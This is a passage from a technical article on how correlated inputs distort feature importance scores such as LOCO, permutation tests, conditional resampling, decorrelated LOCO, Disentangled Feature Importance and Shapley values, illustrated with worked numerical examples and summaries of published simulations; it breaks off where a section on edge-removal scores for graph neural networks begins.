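For example, let c be 0.5, the variance of y be 4 and the variance of the noise in x be 1. The operator response is 0.25 × 4 ÷ 1 = 1. If ρ is 0.9, the Granger score is only 0.19, because dropping y raises the error variance from 1 to 1.19. y still influences x just as strongly, but x already reflects earlier values of y, so the refitted forecast recovers most of the lost information by changing the weight on x from a to a + c × Cov(x, y) ÷ Var(x).

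With more than two series, the loss depends on how much of y's variation all the retained series can predict together. Retaining another series can only increase that amount, so it can only lower y's score. Following Granger's advice to include all the relevant series may rule out a common cause, but any added series that overlaps with y also shrinks y's score, even if y is a real influence.

Correlated inputs can greatly lower a Granger score. Cattafesta and colleagues simulated a flow that carries disturbances down a chain of eight cells. At the peak of the response, the Granger score was 36.6 per cent below the operator response because the downstream cells held delayed copies of the source.

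They also analysed brain scans of 10 people at rest, with 80 regions grouped into eight networks. Averaged across the 56 directed pairs of networks, the Granger score was 39.4 per cent below the operator response when only the receiving network's activity was retained, and 73.0 per cent below when all the other regions were retained too. Both measures come from the same linear model of the scans, so the gap shows how far the two definitions diverge on these data. It does not establish how strongly one brain network influences another.

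### Credit for an input that adds nothing

Fixed-model removal does not refit the model to the remaining inputs, so it can give a high score to an input that is redundant given the others. Suppose that Y = X₁ and that X₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with X₁. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. A trained model predicts Y as 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂.

Training could easily produce such a model. Many training procedures penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for this model and 1 for the correct one. The smaller penalty comes with a mean squared error of only 0.005.

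Replacing X₁ with its average leaves the prediction 0.5X₂. The error, X₁ − 0.5X₂, has a variance of 1 + 0.25 − 0.99 = 0.26, so X₁ scores 0.26 − 0.005 = 0.255. Replacing X₂ leaves the prediction 0.5X₁. The error is also 0.5X₁, with a variance of 0.25, so X₂ scores 0.25 − 0.005 = 0.245. Refitting gives much lower scores, 0.02 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, because the best model without X₁ has an error of 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02 and the best model without X₂ has none.

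Both sets of scores are right. This model's error would rise by 0.245 if X₂ became unavailable and the software filled in its average, but a model trained without X₂ would do just as well as one trained with it.

A fixed-model score misleads a tester who uses it to learn about the data, because other models can fit the same data almost equally well but produce very different scores for the same input.

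| Model | Error with both inputs | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| 2X₁ − X₂ | 0.02 | 3.96 | 0.98 |

X₁ and X₂ are nearly equal in real cases, so the three models make nearly the same predictions. Their predictions diverge only when the two inputs are far apart, and replacing one input with its average creates many such cases. The refitted scores are 0.02 and 0 whichever of the three models the tester started with.

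### A theory of both kinds of score

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) describes this as the difference between an input's importance to a particular model and its importance to the prediction task. Collinearity is linear correlation between inputs. The paper derives how it affects two tests of a linear regression, the permutation test (which the paper calls permute-and-predict) and LOCO. The paper's version of LOCO shuffles the input's column before retraining instead of deleting it, which makes the input useless to the new model in much the same way.

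The data are built from p independent hidden variables, each with a variance of 1. Each of the p inputs equals its own hidden variable plus Δ times the sum of the others, where 0 ≤ Δ < 1. Δ controls the correlation between inputs but is not equal to it. With two inputs, the correlation is r = 2Δ/(1 + Δ²), so Δ = 0.5 gives r = 0.8.

They take the square root of the rise in mean squared error, which puts the scores on the same scale as the weights. For an input with weight β, the results are

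Permute-and-predict = β × √(2 × variance of the input)

LOCO = β × (1 − Δ) × √(1 + c)

Here c is the fraction of the removed input's weight that shifts to each remaining input. Bladen and colleagues conjectured the formula for c and checked it with simulations. The formula also follows directly from the fact that c is the weight of each remaining input in the best linear prediction of the removed one. Since c never exceeds 1/(p − 1), with 12 inputs the last factor is at most 1.04 and LOCO is close to β(1 − Δ).

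The permute-and-predict formula includes the input's variance but not its correlation with other inputs. For two inputs with weights of 1, raising Δ from 0 to 0.5 lowers LOCO from 1 to 0.67 and raises permute-and-predict from 1.41 to 1.58. Permute-and-predict rises only because the variance of each input grows from 1 to 1.25 in this set-up. With the variance held at 1, it would stay at 1.41. The LOCO figure agrees with the earlier derivation, since 0.67² = 0.45 = 1.25 × (1 − 0.8²).

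Bladen and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated data with 3 to 12 inputs and 20 to 2,000 cases, using 100 data sets for each combination. Scores from linear regressions matched the formulas almost perfectly, with small errors in small samples. Scores from random forests followed the same broad trends less closely. For random forests, both scores were clearly below the formulas when the inputs were independent, and LOCO tended to be above its formula when the inputs were strongly correlated.

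The simulations support the direction of the effects in random forests but not the exact formulas. The forests were trained on the same kind of data as the regressions, with a linear outcome, identical weights and one pattern of correlation, so the simulations do not cover nonlinear data. The paper's conclusion that the theory generalises very well to other models such as random forests therefore seems too strong.

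### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A linear model applies the same weights everywhere, including to combinations of inputs that never occur. More flexible models can behave erratically on such combinations, and removal tests that change one input at a time create many of them. In the near-copy example, when X₂ = 2, X₁ averages 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Replacing X₁ with 0 puts it 14 standard deviations below that average.

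A model that averages two small decision trees shows how this can create a score. Suppose the trees learn from cases in which X₁ and X₂ are nearly equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y = X₁. One tree splits the cases at X₁ = 0.5 and the other at X₂ = 0.5. Each predicts 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half. When both inputs are 0.1, both trees predict 0.25. If shuffling changes X₂ to 0.9, the correct answer is still 0.1, but the second tree now predicts 0.75, so the average prediction rises to 0.5. The squared error grows from about 0.02 to 0.16, which gives X₂ a positive score even though Y does not depend on it.

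Hooker and colleagues observed the same thing in full-sized forests trained on 200 cases, with Y = X₁ plus a little noise and a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. The forests' predictions followed X₁ where there were data, but also depended on X₂ in the empty regions, which raised X₂'s score. Neural networks trained on the same data differed much more from one another in the empty regions, which can also increase an input's apparent importance.

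Their main simulation had ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first five had a weight of 1, the sixth had no effect, and the last four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two inputs were correlated. In each of 50 runs, with 2,000 cases per run, they trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

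When the inputs were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in the true order. At a correlation setting of 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the network ranked the first two inputs above the three others of equal weight, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2.

Larger samples did not always remove the error. In a second version, Hooker and colleagues gave the two correlated inputs a weight of 0.8, so that their correct average rank was 4, counting from the least important. Large samples removed the error when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank fell as the sample grew but stayed at 5 or above.

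Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, repeated the main simulation with 1,000 data sets for each setting. They also found that permutation importance in random forests ranked the correlated inputs too high, and that this error grew as the correlation rose. When they gave the first input no effect but kept its correlation with the second, it ranked too high once the correlation reached 0.5.

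Besides extrapolation, the way trees choose splits also leads forests to favour correlated inputs. Bladen and colleagues consider an outcome with four inputs of weight 2, two of which are nearly identical. A tree uses one input for each split. Splitting on either near-copy captures almost the whole effect of both, so each looks like an input of weight 4 and tends to be chosen early. If the near-copies had opposite signs, their effects would largely cancel and the tree would undervalue them.

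How distorted a score looks depends on which reference value the tester regards as correct. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the simulation and calculated the score that each correlated input would have if the model were perfect and the substitute values respected the correlation. That score was 0.1667 when the inputs were independent and 0.0332 at a correlation setting of 0.9. Ordinary shuffling at 0.9 gave scores near 0.1667 for the linear regression and the neural network, and higher scores for the forest.

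With a perfect model, ordinary shuffling correctly gives a score of 0.1667, so only the forest's excess over 0.1667 reflects errors in the model. Borgonovo and colleagues treat 0.0332 as the truth and the ordinary scores as inflated, but the gap between 0.0332 and 0.1667 comes from using two different definitions of importance. Borgonovo and colleagues' networks were less affected than those of Hooker and colleagues, perhaps because those networks fitted the data almost perfectly.

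Real data can distort the scores much more. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs on the Boston Housing data, which record house values in thousands of dollars for 506 areas. The model explained about 92 per cent of the variance in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220, even though predicting the average value for every area would give an error of only about 84. When they allowed only plausible replacement values, the score fell to 0.72.

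SHAP had the same problem because it also combines values from different cases. To explain a prediction of 6.0 for one area, it used altered cases for which the regression predicted values as low as −1,000, or minus a million dollars. The random forest's scores changed much less when the researchers restricted the substitutes. This is expected because a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions cannot leave the range of those outcomes.

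The choice of test can affect which inputs a tester keeps. Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high under the permutation test but quite low when they retrained the forest with the temperature column shuffled. They note that a tester using the permutation test might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

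Retraining on a shuffled column can mislead too. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added noise columns that each had a correlation of 0.7 with one of ten real inputs but added no information about the outcome. They shuffled the noise columns, retrained the model and tested whether its error had risen. The test should have found a rise about 5 per cent of the time, but in many settings it found one far more often, especially when there were many noise columns. Shuffling had removed the columns' correlation with the real inputs as well as their relation to the outcome, so the original and retrained models differed in more than the information available to them.

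### Inputs that work in combination

Removing one input at a time can also misrepresent independent inputs if the model combines them with a rule such as "or" or "and". Suppose a model outputs 1 when X₁ or X₂ is true and 0 otherwise, and both are true in the case being tested. The tester removes an input by setting it to false and measures the squared error. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, like the two identical keys. If the rule is "X₁ and X₂", removing either input changes the output to 0, so both receive full credit.

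| Rule, with both inputs true | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ or X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores from removing one input at a time add up to 0 under "or" and 2 under "and", although removing both inputs has an effect of 1 under either rule. Shapley values would give each input 0.5 under both rules, so they would add up to the correct total but wouldn't distinguish the two rules.

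Averaging over many cases can also hide the difference. If each input is true half the time and the two are independent, X₁ matters under "or" only when it is true and X₂ is false, and under "and" only when both are true. Each of these happens in a quarter of cases, so removing either input alone gives a score of 0.25 under both rules. Only removing both inputs together distinguishes the rules, giving a score of 0.75 for "or" and 0.25 for "and".

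When the model is fixed, correlation between the inputs lowers their single scores under "or" and raises them under "and". At a correlation of 0.9, both inputs are true in 47.5 per cent of cases, and X₁ alone is true in 2.5 per cent, so the score of X₁ is 0.025 under "or" and 0.475 under "and". Refitting gives the same score under both rules. This score falls from 0.125 for independent inputs to 0.024 at a correlation of 0.9, because the new model can use the remaining input to estimate the missing one.

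### Inputs that stand in for an unmeasured cause

The examples so far assume that the data include every input that affects the outcome. If a cause is missing, a correlated input can take its place, as barometer readings can for air pressure. Suppose Y equals a hidden variable A, and the only recorded input, X, has a correlation of 0.9 with A. A and X both have a variance of 1. The best model predicts Y as 0.9X, and removing X raises the error by 0.81. X is important to the model, but changing X would have no effect on Y. If the data included A, refitting the model would give X a score of zero.

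An input with a real effect can also absorb the effect of a missing one, just as the refitted forecasts of Cattafesta and colleagues absorbed the influence of y. Suppose Y = X₁ + A, where X₁ and A each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If A is missing, the best model gives X₁ a weight of 1.8, and refitting without X₁ produces a score of 1.8² = 3.24. If A is present, the weight on X₁ is 1 and its score is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Raising X₁ by one unit while A stays the same increases Y by one unit in either case, so the ninefold difference in score comes only from whether the data set includes A.

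## Corrections for correlated columns in a table

Statisticians have proposed several adjustments to the removal test for correlated columns, though they disagree about whether a low score for shared information is an error at all. No adjustment can account for a cause that is missing from the data set. The methods are easiest to compare on Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where each input has mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Removing either input alone, as LOCO does, raises the error by 0.19, while removing both raises it by 3.8.

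### Whether a low score is an error

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two blood tests that largely measure the same thing. If a hospital already runs one of them, paying for the other would reduce its error by only 0.19, which is the figure it needs to decide whether to add the second test. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls this conditional importance, meaning what an input contributes after all the others are in the model.

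Each score assumes that the other input stays in the model, so a hospital that runs both tests should drop only one, refit and score again. The remaining test then scores 3.61.

People who want to know what Y depends on object to the low score. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, compare LOCO with the weights in a linear regression. Correlation makes a weight harder to estimate but does not change it. In the example, a one-unit rise in X₁ raises Y by one unit at any correlation, however low the LOCO score. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that a low score does no harm in some applications.

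Statisticians have had the same argument about the permutation test, which can give high scores to inputs with no effect of their own. A letter about random forests, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, calls this behaviour "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance, but warns that it will surprise anyone used to regression weights. *MCIR* (2026) similarly argues that correlated inputs can receive different Shapley values under different valid formulas because the formulas estimate different quantities.

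This seems the right way to settle the dispute. The 0.19 correctly measures what X₁ adds to the prediction, but not how strongly Y depends on X₁. Most of the proposed corrections estimate a different quantity, so a tester needs to know which quantity each one estimates.

### Resampling an input given the others

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) attributed the high scores of correlated inputs to the way trees choose their splits and to shuffling a column without regard to the other columns. They proposed a conditional permutation test, which accounts for the other inputs when shuffling. For example, the tester might swap the number of rooms only between houses of similar floor area.

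The score depends on how similar cases must be in X₂ for their X₁ values to be shuffled together. With the true model and normally distributed inputs, shuffling X₁ across the whole data set gives a score of 2. Shuffling it separately among cases with X₂ above zero and cases with X₂ below zero gives 0.97, and narrower groups bring the score down towards 0.38. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, added a threshold that lets the user move the test towards either extreme.

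The limit of 0.38 is exactly twice the LOCO score, for the following reason:

1. Let X₁′ be the substitute for X₁. Among cases with the same X₂, both are independent draws from one distribution, with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
2. The true model predicts X₁ + X₂ before the substitution and X₁′ + X₂ after it, so the substitution adds X₁ − X₁′ to the error.
3. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so the mean squared error rises by 0.38.
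4. A refitted model uses the average of X₁ given X₂ instead of a random draw, so its error rises by only 0.19.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* proves that the factor of two holds for any true regression function under squared error, and halves the conditional score to make the two measures equal. The two measures can still differ under other losses.

Conditional resampling therefore does not restore credit for shared information. Its score, like LOCO's, approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticises it for substantially underestimating the importance of highly correlated inputs.

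Conditional resampling does correct the opposite fault, which is giving credit to an input that adds nothing. If X₂ gives no information about Y beyond what X₁ gives, replacing X₂ with a fresh draw from its distribution given X₁ leaves the expected loss unchanged, whatever the model. In the earlier example, Y = X₁, the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.99, and the trained model is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. Replacing X₂ with its average gave X₂ a score of 0.245. Conditional resampling gives X₂ a score of zero and X₁ a score of 0.02, which match the refitted scores without any retraining.

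Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, compared conditional resampling with three methods that retrain the model after deleting the column, shuffling it or resampling it conditionally. They used the ten-input simulation described earlier, with ten data sets of 200 cases. All four methods ranked the inputs similarly for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. At a correlation setting of 0.9, all four also lowered the importance of the two correlated inputs, which Hooker and Mentch call the "compensation effect". They suggest that dividing the importance by an appropriate quantity could undo this effect. In the running example, that quantity would be the variance of X₁ that X₂ cannot predict, which gives 0.19 ÷ 0.19 = 1, the square of the weight. But the calculation is exact only for linear models.

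Hooker and Mentch could calculate the conditional distribution because they had designed the simulation. With real data, the tester has to estimate it, and each method has a weakness. Shuffling an input within groups of similar cases fails when the input is correlated with many others. Few cases match on all of those inputs, so the groups have to include less similar cases, and the shuffle again produces implausible combinations.

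Another method predicts the input from the other inputs and adds the prediction error of a randomly chosen case. This assumes that the errors have the same distribution whatever the values of the other inputs. If a mansion is 90 square metres smaller than predicted from its number of rooms, adding that error to a flat's predicted area of 70 square metres gives an area of −20 square metres.

A tester can also use knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the inputs that reproduce the correlations among them. Liang and colleagues tested a score that replaces an input with its knockoff. With a correctly specified linear regression, the score ranked the two correlated inputs correctly up to a correlation of about 0.5, but ranked them increasingly too low as the correlation rose further. They proved that with two inputs, the knockoff of X₁ is uncorrelated with X₁ only if the inputs' correlation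 r is at most 0.5. Above that, the correlation between X₁ and its knockoff is 2r − 1, which is 0.8 when r is 0.9.

Any plausible substitute for X₁ would have this property, although Liang and colleagues treat it as a failure of the knockoff method. A fresh draw of X₁ given X₂ has a correlation of r² = 0.81 with the original because both depend on X₂. In the running example, the knockoff score is 0.40 and the conditional resampling score is 0.38. Both are low because X₁ varies little once X₂ is fixed.

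### Treating correlated inputs as a group

The most reliable check for compensation that Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then retrain. In the running example, this method gives the full 3.8. The tester has to choose the groups, and the result does not show how much each input in a group contributes. That breakdown is unnecessary if the question is about the whole group, such as whether blood tests as a whole help to predict a disease.

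Replacing a group of correlated columns with its average is riskier. When Liang and colleagues averaged two inputs, only one of which had an effect, the average ranked noticeably lower under the knockoff and permutation tests than in a linear regression, unless the two inputs were strongly correlated.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, use groups to score individual inputs:

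1. Find the inputs that are correlated with the one under test when the outcome is held fixed.
2. Set those inputs aside.
3. Train one random forest on the remaining inputs plus the one under test, and another on the remaining inputs alone.
4. Report the difference in accuracy as the importance of the input.

A second version first sorts all the inputs into separate clusters, then sets aside the other inputs in the tested input's cluster. Both versions delete columns instead of shuffling them. In the paper's tests, deleting or shuffling one column made almost no difference to accuracy, but shuffling three or more reduced accuracy more than deleting them, because the trees sometimes split on the noise.

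This procedure measures what an input adds to the inputs unrelated to it. The running example has no unrelated inputs, so under squared error each input would score 3.61, the value it has alone. The two scores add up to 7.22, nearly twice the value of the pair together. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates importance somewhat, but they expect the excess to be negligible when the remaining inputs predict reasonably well.

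Holding the outcome fixed in step 1 can also hide the correlation that the method is meant to detect. Once Y is fixed, a higher X₁ requires a lower X₂ to give the same total. If the noise in the running example has a variance of 0.2, the correlation between the inputs drops from 0.9 to −0.03. The method would then treat them as unrelated and leave each with a score of 0.19.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on public data sets for which nobody knows the correct scores. One contains seven measurements for each of 210 wheat kernels from three varieties. Compactness, which is calculated from area and perimeter, scored almost zero in the ordinary forest and slightly higher after the correction. In the heart disease data, the correction raised the scores for age and sex from near zero to high.

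They judged these changes against medical knowledge, such as the fact that age matters to the heart. This is weak evidence, because an input can matter to a disease without adding much to a particular set of measurements. They also argued that most columns should score well because researchers had chosen them for their relevance. By that reasoning, any method that raises scores would look better. Where their two versions disagreed on the liver, heart and obesity data, they preferred the higher score.

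### Decorrelated LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose calculating LOCO for an imaginary population in which the input under test is independent of the others. Each input keeps its own distribution, and Y depends on the inputs as before. X₂ then gives no information about X₁, so dropping X₁ raises the error by the whole variance of X₁, which is 1. The score is therefore 1 whatever the real correlation.

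The imaginary population contains many cases with high X₁ and low X₂, but the real data contain very few. The estimate therefore depends on how the model extrapolates, a weakness it shares with ordinary shuffling. In the running example, decorrelated LOCO is exactly half the ordinary permutation score of the true model.

Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore restrict the form of the model. Their simplest version assumes that X₁ contributes β × X₁ and lets the other inputs contribute in any way. In the running example the calculation is:

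1. Predict Y from X₂. The part left over is Y − 1.9X₂.
2. Predict X₁ from X₂. The part left over is X₁ − 0.9X₂.
3. Fit a line that predicts the remainder of Y from the remainder of X₁. Its slope is β = 0.19 ÷ 0.19 = 1.
4. Multiply β² by the variance of X₁, which gives 1.

At a correlation of 0.9, only 19 per cent of the variance of X₁ helps to estimate the slope, so 1,000 cases estimate it about as precisely as 190 cases with independent inputs would. At a correlation of 0.99, the equivalent is only about 20 cases. Decorrelated LOCO removes the effect of correlation from the score but widens the confidence intervals.

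They tested several versions in four simulations, each with 10,000 cases and repeated 100 times. The table shows how often the confidence interval contained the correct decorrelated score when they used additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. Z stands for the other inputs. In all but the second simulation, the restricted versions could use a curve in X instead of a straight line.

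| Outcome, apart from noise | LOCO | Unrestricted version | Restricted, no interactions | Restricted, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X³ | 0% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| 2X₁X₂ | 0% | 88% | 0% | 92% |
| X²(X + 1.4) + 2.8Z² | 98% | 20% | 98% | 98% |
| 2X² + XZ₁ | 0% | 83% | 0% | 85% |

LOCO's zeros arise because it estimates a different quantity, and they don't show that it estimates that quantity badly. The version with interactions did best, but its results also depended on the kind of model. Its coverage fell to 30 per cent for the first outcome with random forests and to zero for the last outcome with linear regressions. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that no method does well in every case.

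They also tried discarding every input whose correlation with X exceeded 0.5 and then running ordinary LOCO, much as Zhou and colleagues later did with their own measure of correlation. The results were disappointing. With additive models, coverage was the same as for the restricted version without interactions, including the two cases where it was zero.

### Disentangled Feature Importance

The score in *Disentangled Feature Importance* shows where the predictive signal appears among overlapping measurements. Du, Roeder and Wasserman first convert the inputs into independent hidden factors, then score the factors, and finally pass the scores back to the inputs. With normally distributed inputs, the running example works out as follows:

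1. Write the inputs in terms of two independent factors with a variance of 1: X₁ = 0.85Z₁ + 0.53Z₂ and X₂ = 0.53Z₁ + 0.85Z₂. These weights reproduce the correlation of 0.9.
2. Rewrite the outcome as Y = 1.38Z₁ + 1.38Z₂ + noise. The factors are independent, so removing either one raises the error by 1.38² = 1.9.
3. Square the weights from step 1 to pass the scores back. X₁ receives 0.72 of the score of Z₁ and 0.28 of the score of Z₂, which comes to 1.9. X₂ also receives 1.9.

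The two scores add up to 3.8, so the method restores all the shared credit. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs, it reproduces a decomposition of the explained variance that Genizi published in 1993.

The drawback is that an input can receive a positive score without affecting the outcome. If Y = X₁ + noise, X₁ scores 0.595, and X₂ scores 0.405 only because it is correlated with X₁. Du and colleagues intend this, and warn that a high score does not make an input indispensable or a good candidate for a minimal set.

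Many sets of independent factors can represent the same inputs, and the scores depend on which set is used. The default mapping pairs the inputs with independent normal factors to minimize the average squared distance between them, apart from a small amount of deliberate blurring. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are exact copies with a variance of 1, and that removing both raises the error by 4. Without the blurring, the default mapping gives each copy a score of 2. Du and colleagues apply another mapping to the same case, in which one factor equals the shared input and the other is unrelated noise, and each copy receives the full 4. They acknowledge that the mapping is part of the score's definition and recommend reporting it.

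The simulations used 2,000 cases, 100 repetitions and random forests. In the simplest one, Y was 5X₁ plus noise, and X₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with X₁ but no effect on Y. The formulas give X₁ a LOCO score of 9 out of a total signal variance of 25, and disentangled scores of 17 for X₁ and 8 for X₂. In the experiment, the LOCO score for X₁ shrank, while its disentangled, Shapley and decorrelated scores were all at least 16. Only the disentangled and Shapley scores for X₂ were noticeably above zero.

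With a cosine curve for each of two inputs, only the disentangled scores added up to roughly the correct total. Shapley values fell well short because of estimation error, since exact Shapley values must add up to the total.

Another simulation shows a weakness in the disentangled score. Y was again 5X₁ plus noise, but X₂ was 3X₁² plus noise, so X₂ revealed the size of X₁ without its sign. The score gave X₂ some credit, which Du and colleagues defend on the grounds that knowing the size of X₁ may help prediction. It cannot help here under squared error, because positive and negative values of X₁ are equally likely for any given X₂. The best prediction from X₂ alone is therefore always zero, and X₂ adds nothing once X₁ is in the model.

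They also applied the method to 611 HIV samples, with 832 features in 14 groups, to find which groups help predict resistance to the antibody VRC01. The three highest-scoring groups concerned the antibody's binding site, the sites that vary along with it, and nearby sugar attachments. An earlier analysis with a different measure had also pointed to binding and sugar-related features. The leading groups were strongly correlated with one another, and LOCO scores tend to shrink when groups are correlated. As with the heart data, nobody knows the correct scores.

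### Shapley values and a known causal order

A Shapley value averages what an input adds over every order in which the inputs could enter the model. With the two inputs here, X₁ adds 3.61 if it enters first and 0.19 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 1.9. This equals its disentangled score, as it always does for a linear model with two standardised, normally distributed inputs. The two scores can differ with three or more inputs.

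Verdinelli and Wasserman object that most of the subsets in the average make models too poor to use, so it is unclear why they should affect an input's importance. They also object that splitting the score equally between copies shrinks each copy's score as copies accumulate. Suppose Y = 2X₁ + noise and the table contains 20 identical copies of X₁, each with a variance of 1. Every copy then scores 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, while decorrelated LOCO gives X₁ the full 4. But nobody can tell from the data which copy Y depends on, and Verdinelli and Wasserman note that the confidence interval for the 4 would be infinitely wide.

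The equal split follows from symmetry, one of the axioms that define Shapley values. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop that axiom so that a tester can use knowledge of which inputs cause others. That knowledge supplies the order among inputs that was missing from Schwab and Karlen's argument. If X₁ causes X₂, the tester can average only over orders in which X₁ comes first, which gives X₁ 3.61 and X₂ 0.19. Putting effects before causes swaps the two scores, and the total is 3.8 either way.

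The tester does not need a complete causal diagram. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of the other eight inputs in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict later inputs such as marital status, occupation and working hours. It accounted for about 3 per cent of the accuracy, which is a large share because the network was right 85 per cent of the time and always predicting the larger income class would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

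In the same experiment, the scores depended on how Frye and colleagues filled in missing inputs. When they ignored the known inputs, which can produce combinations such as "never married" and "husband", marital status scored higher than relationship within the household. When they drew the missing values conditional on the known ones, the two inputs scored the same because they are so closely correlated.

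Frye and colleagues reverse the order for questions of discrimination. In their example of college admissions, an applicant's choice of department can legitimately affect the result. Placing gender after department measures only the influence of gender that the choice of department does not explain.

The data alone cannot confirm the causal order, and a wrong order moves most of the credit to the wrong input. Even with the correct order, the score may not measure a causal effect. If X₁ precedes X₂ but a hidden cause drives both, X₁ still gets the credit for everything they share.

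### Adding a sufficiency test

All of these methods produce one number per input. A simple alternative is to report the LOCO score alongside the score of the input on its own, which *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* calls marginal importance. For X₁ these are 0.19 and 3.61, so X₁ alone supplies 95 per cent of the available 3.8 but is hardly necessary while X₂ is present. An input with no effect can also score well on its own. If Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ scores 0.81 alone and zero under LOCO.

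*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) combines the two tests in a method called FANS, which explains single predictions of a fixed model. An input, or set of inputs, scores highly if altering it changes the prediction and altering everything else does not. FANS uses two stages to estimate the probability that both conditions hold. It first selects real cases that resemble the one being explained and in which one of the two alterations has the required result. It then makes the other alteration to those cases and counts how often that also has the required result.

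Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that answers "true" when X₁ − X₂ is greater than 1 and ignores X₃. When all three inputs are 1, the answer is "false", and setting any one of them to zero doesn't change it. Ordinary removal therefore gives X₁ and the irrelevant X₃ the same score, zero. FANS can distinguish them because it also examines similar cases, and in some of those, changing X₁ changes the answer.

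Correlation can still lower the score. For example, suppose both inputs are true in the case being explained, and the model outputs 1 when X₁ or X₂ is true. X₁ gets credit from comparison cases in which it is true and X₂ is false. If each input is true half the time, X₂ is false in 50 per cent of the cases with X₁ true when the inputs are independent, but in only 5 per cent when their correlation is 0.9. FANS also replaces inputs with fixed baseline values, so it can still create off-distribution inputs.

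The experiments tested FANS on images and graphs but not tables. On an index of how strongly removing the highest-ranked pixels affects the model, FANS scored 74.5 for handwritten digits and 63.6 for small colour photographs, while the next best scores were 73.3 and 63.5. The gap was wider on a citation network, where removing the parts FANS selected changed 76 per cent of predictions, compared with 52 per cent for the next best method. Keeping only the parts FANS selected changed no predictions.

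Chen and colleagues also tested the method on two citation networks with each half disabled in turn. Keeping only the selected parts preserved far fewer predictions when the sufficiency half was disabled. When they disabled the necessity half instead, the selection included redundant material, so removing the selected parts changed far fewer predictions.

### Choosing a correction

The table gives the exact scores at a correlation of 0.9, assuming the true model and normally distributed inputs. In the last column, X₂ has no effect on Y. FANS is absent because it produces a probability for one prediction rather than a rise in error.

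| Method | Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise: X₁, X₂ | Y = X₁ + noise: X₁, X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.19, 0 |
| Conditional resampling | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.38, 0 |
| Ordinary shuffling | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Input alone | 3.61, 3.61 | 1, 0.81 |
| Disentangled Feature Importance | 1.9, 1.9 | 0.595, 0.405 |
| Shapley value | 1.9, 1.9 | 0.595, 0.405 |
| Shapley value, X₁ first | 3.61, 0.19 | 1, 0 |
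| Shapley value, X₂ first | 0.19, 3.61 | 0.19, 0.81 |
| Removing both inputs | 3.8 for the pair | 1 for the pair |

LOCO suits someone deciding which measurements to pay for, provided they drop one input at a time and refit after each decision. If retraining takes too much compute, conditional resampling measures nearly the same thing, and halving its score puts it on the LOCO scale when the model is accurate. Conditional resampling also suits an auditor checking whether a particular trained model gets any information from a column that it could not get from the others.

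Decorrelated LOCO best suits a scientist asking how strongly Y responds to X₁ while X₂ stays the same. It needs enough cases in which the two inputs don't move together, and it can mislead if the data omit a common cause.

Disentangled Feature Importance and Shapley values are both reasonable ways to describe where a signal appears among overlapping measurements, such as genes in one pathway. The tester should report LOCO scores beside them, so that readers do not conclude that the prediction needs an input just because the input carries a share of the signal. When the causal order is well established, as with age and education, the asymmetric Shapley value takes it into account. To test whether a whole set of related columns matters, the tester can remove the set and retrain once, without dividing credit among the columns.

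## Running the test on a graph, edge by edge

LOCO deletes a column from the training data and refits the model. This usually can't be done with an edge, because each graph has its own edges, so most removal tests on graphs keep the trained model fixed and delete edges from one graph at a time. Gem, published by Lin and colleagues in 2021, bases this procedure on Granger's definition. They believed it was the first causal method for explaining GNNs. Gem deletes edges to find an explanatory subgraph for each training example, then trains another network to predict such subgraphs for new graphs, much as CXPlain predicts removal scores for tables and images.

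### The score of an edge

Write G for the computation graph, e for an edge, f for the trained GNN, y for the true label and L for the loss. The score of the edge is

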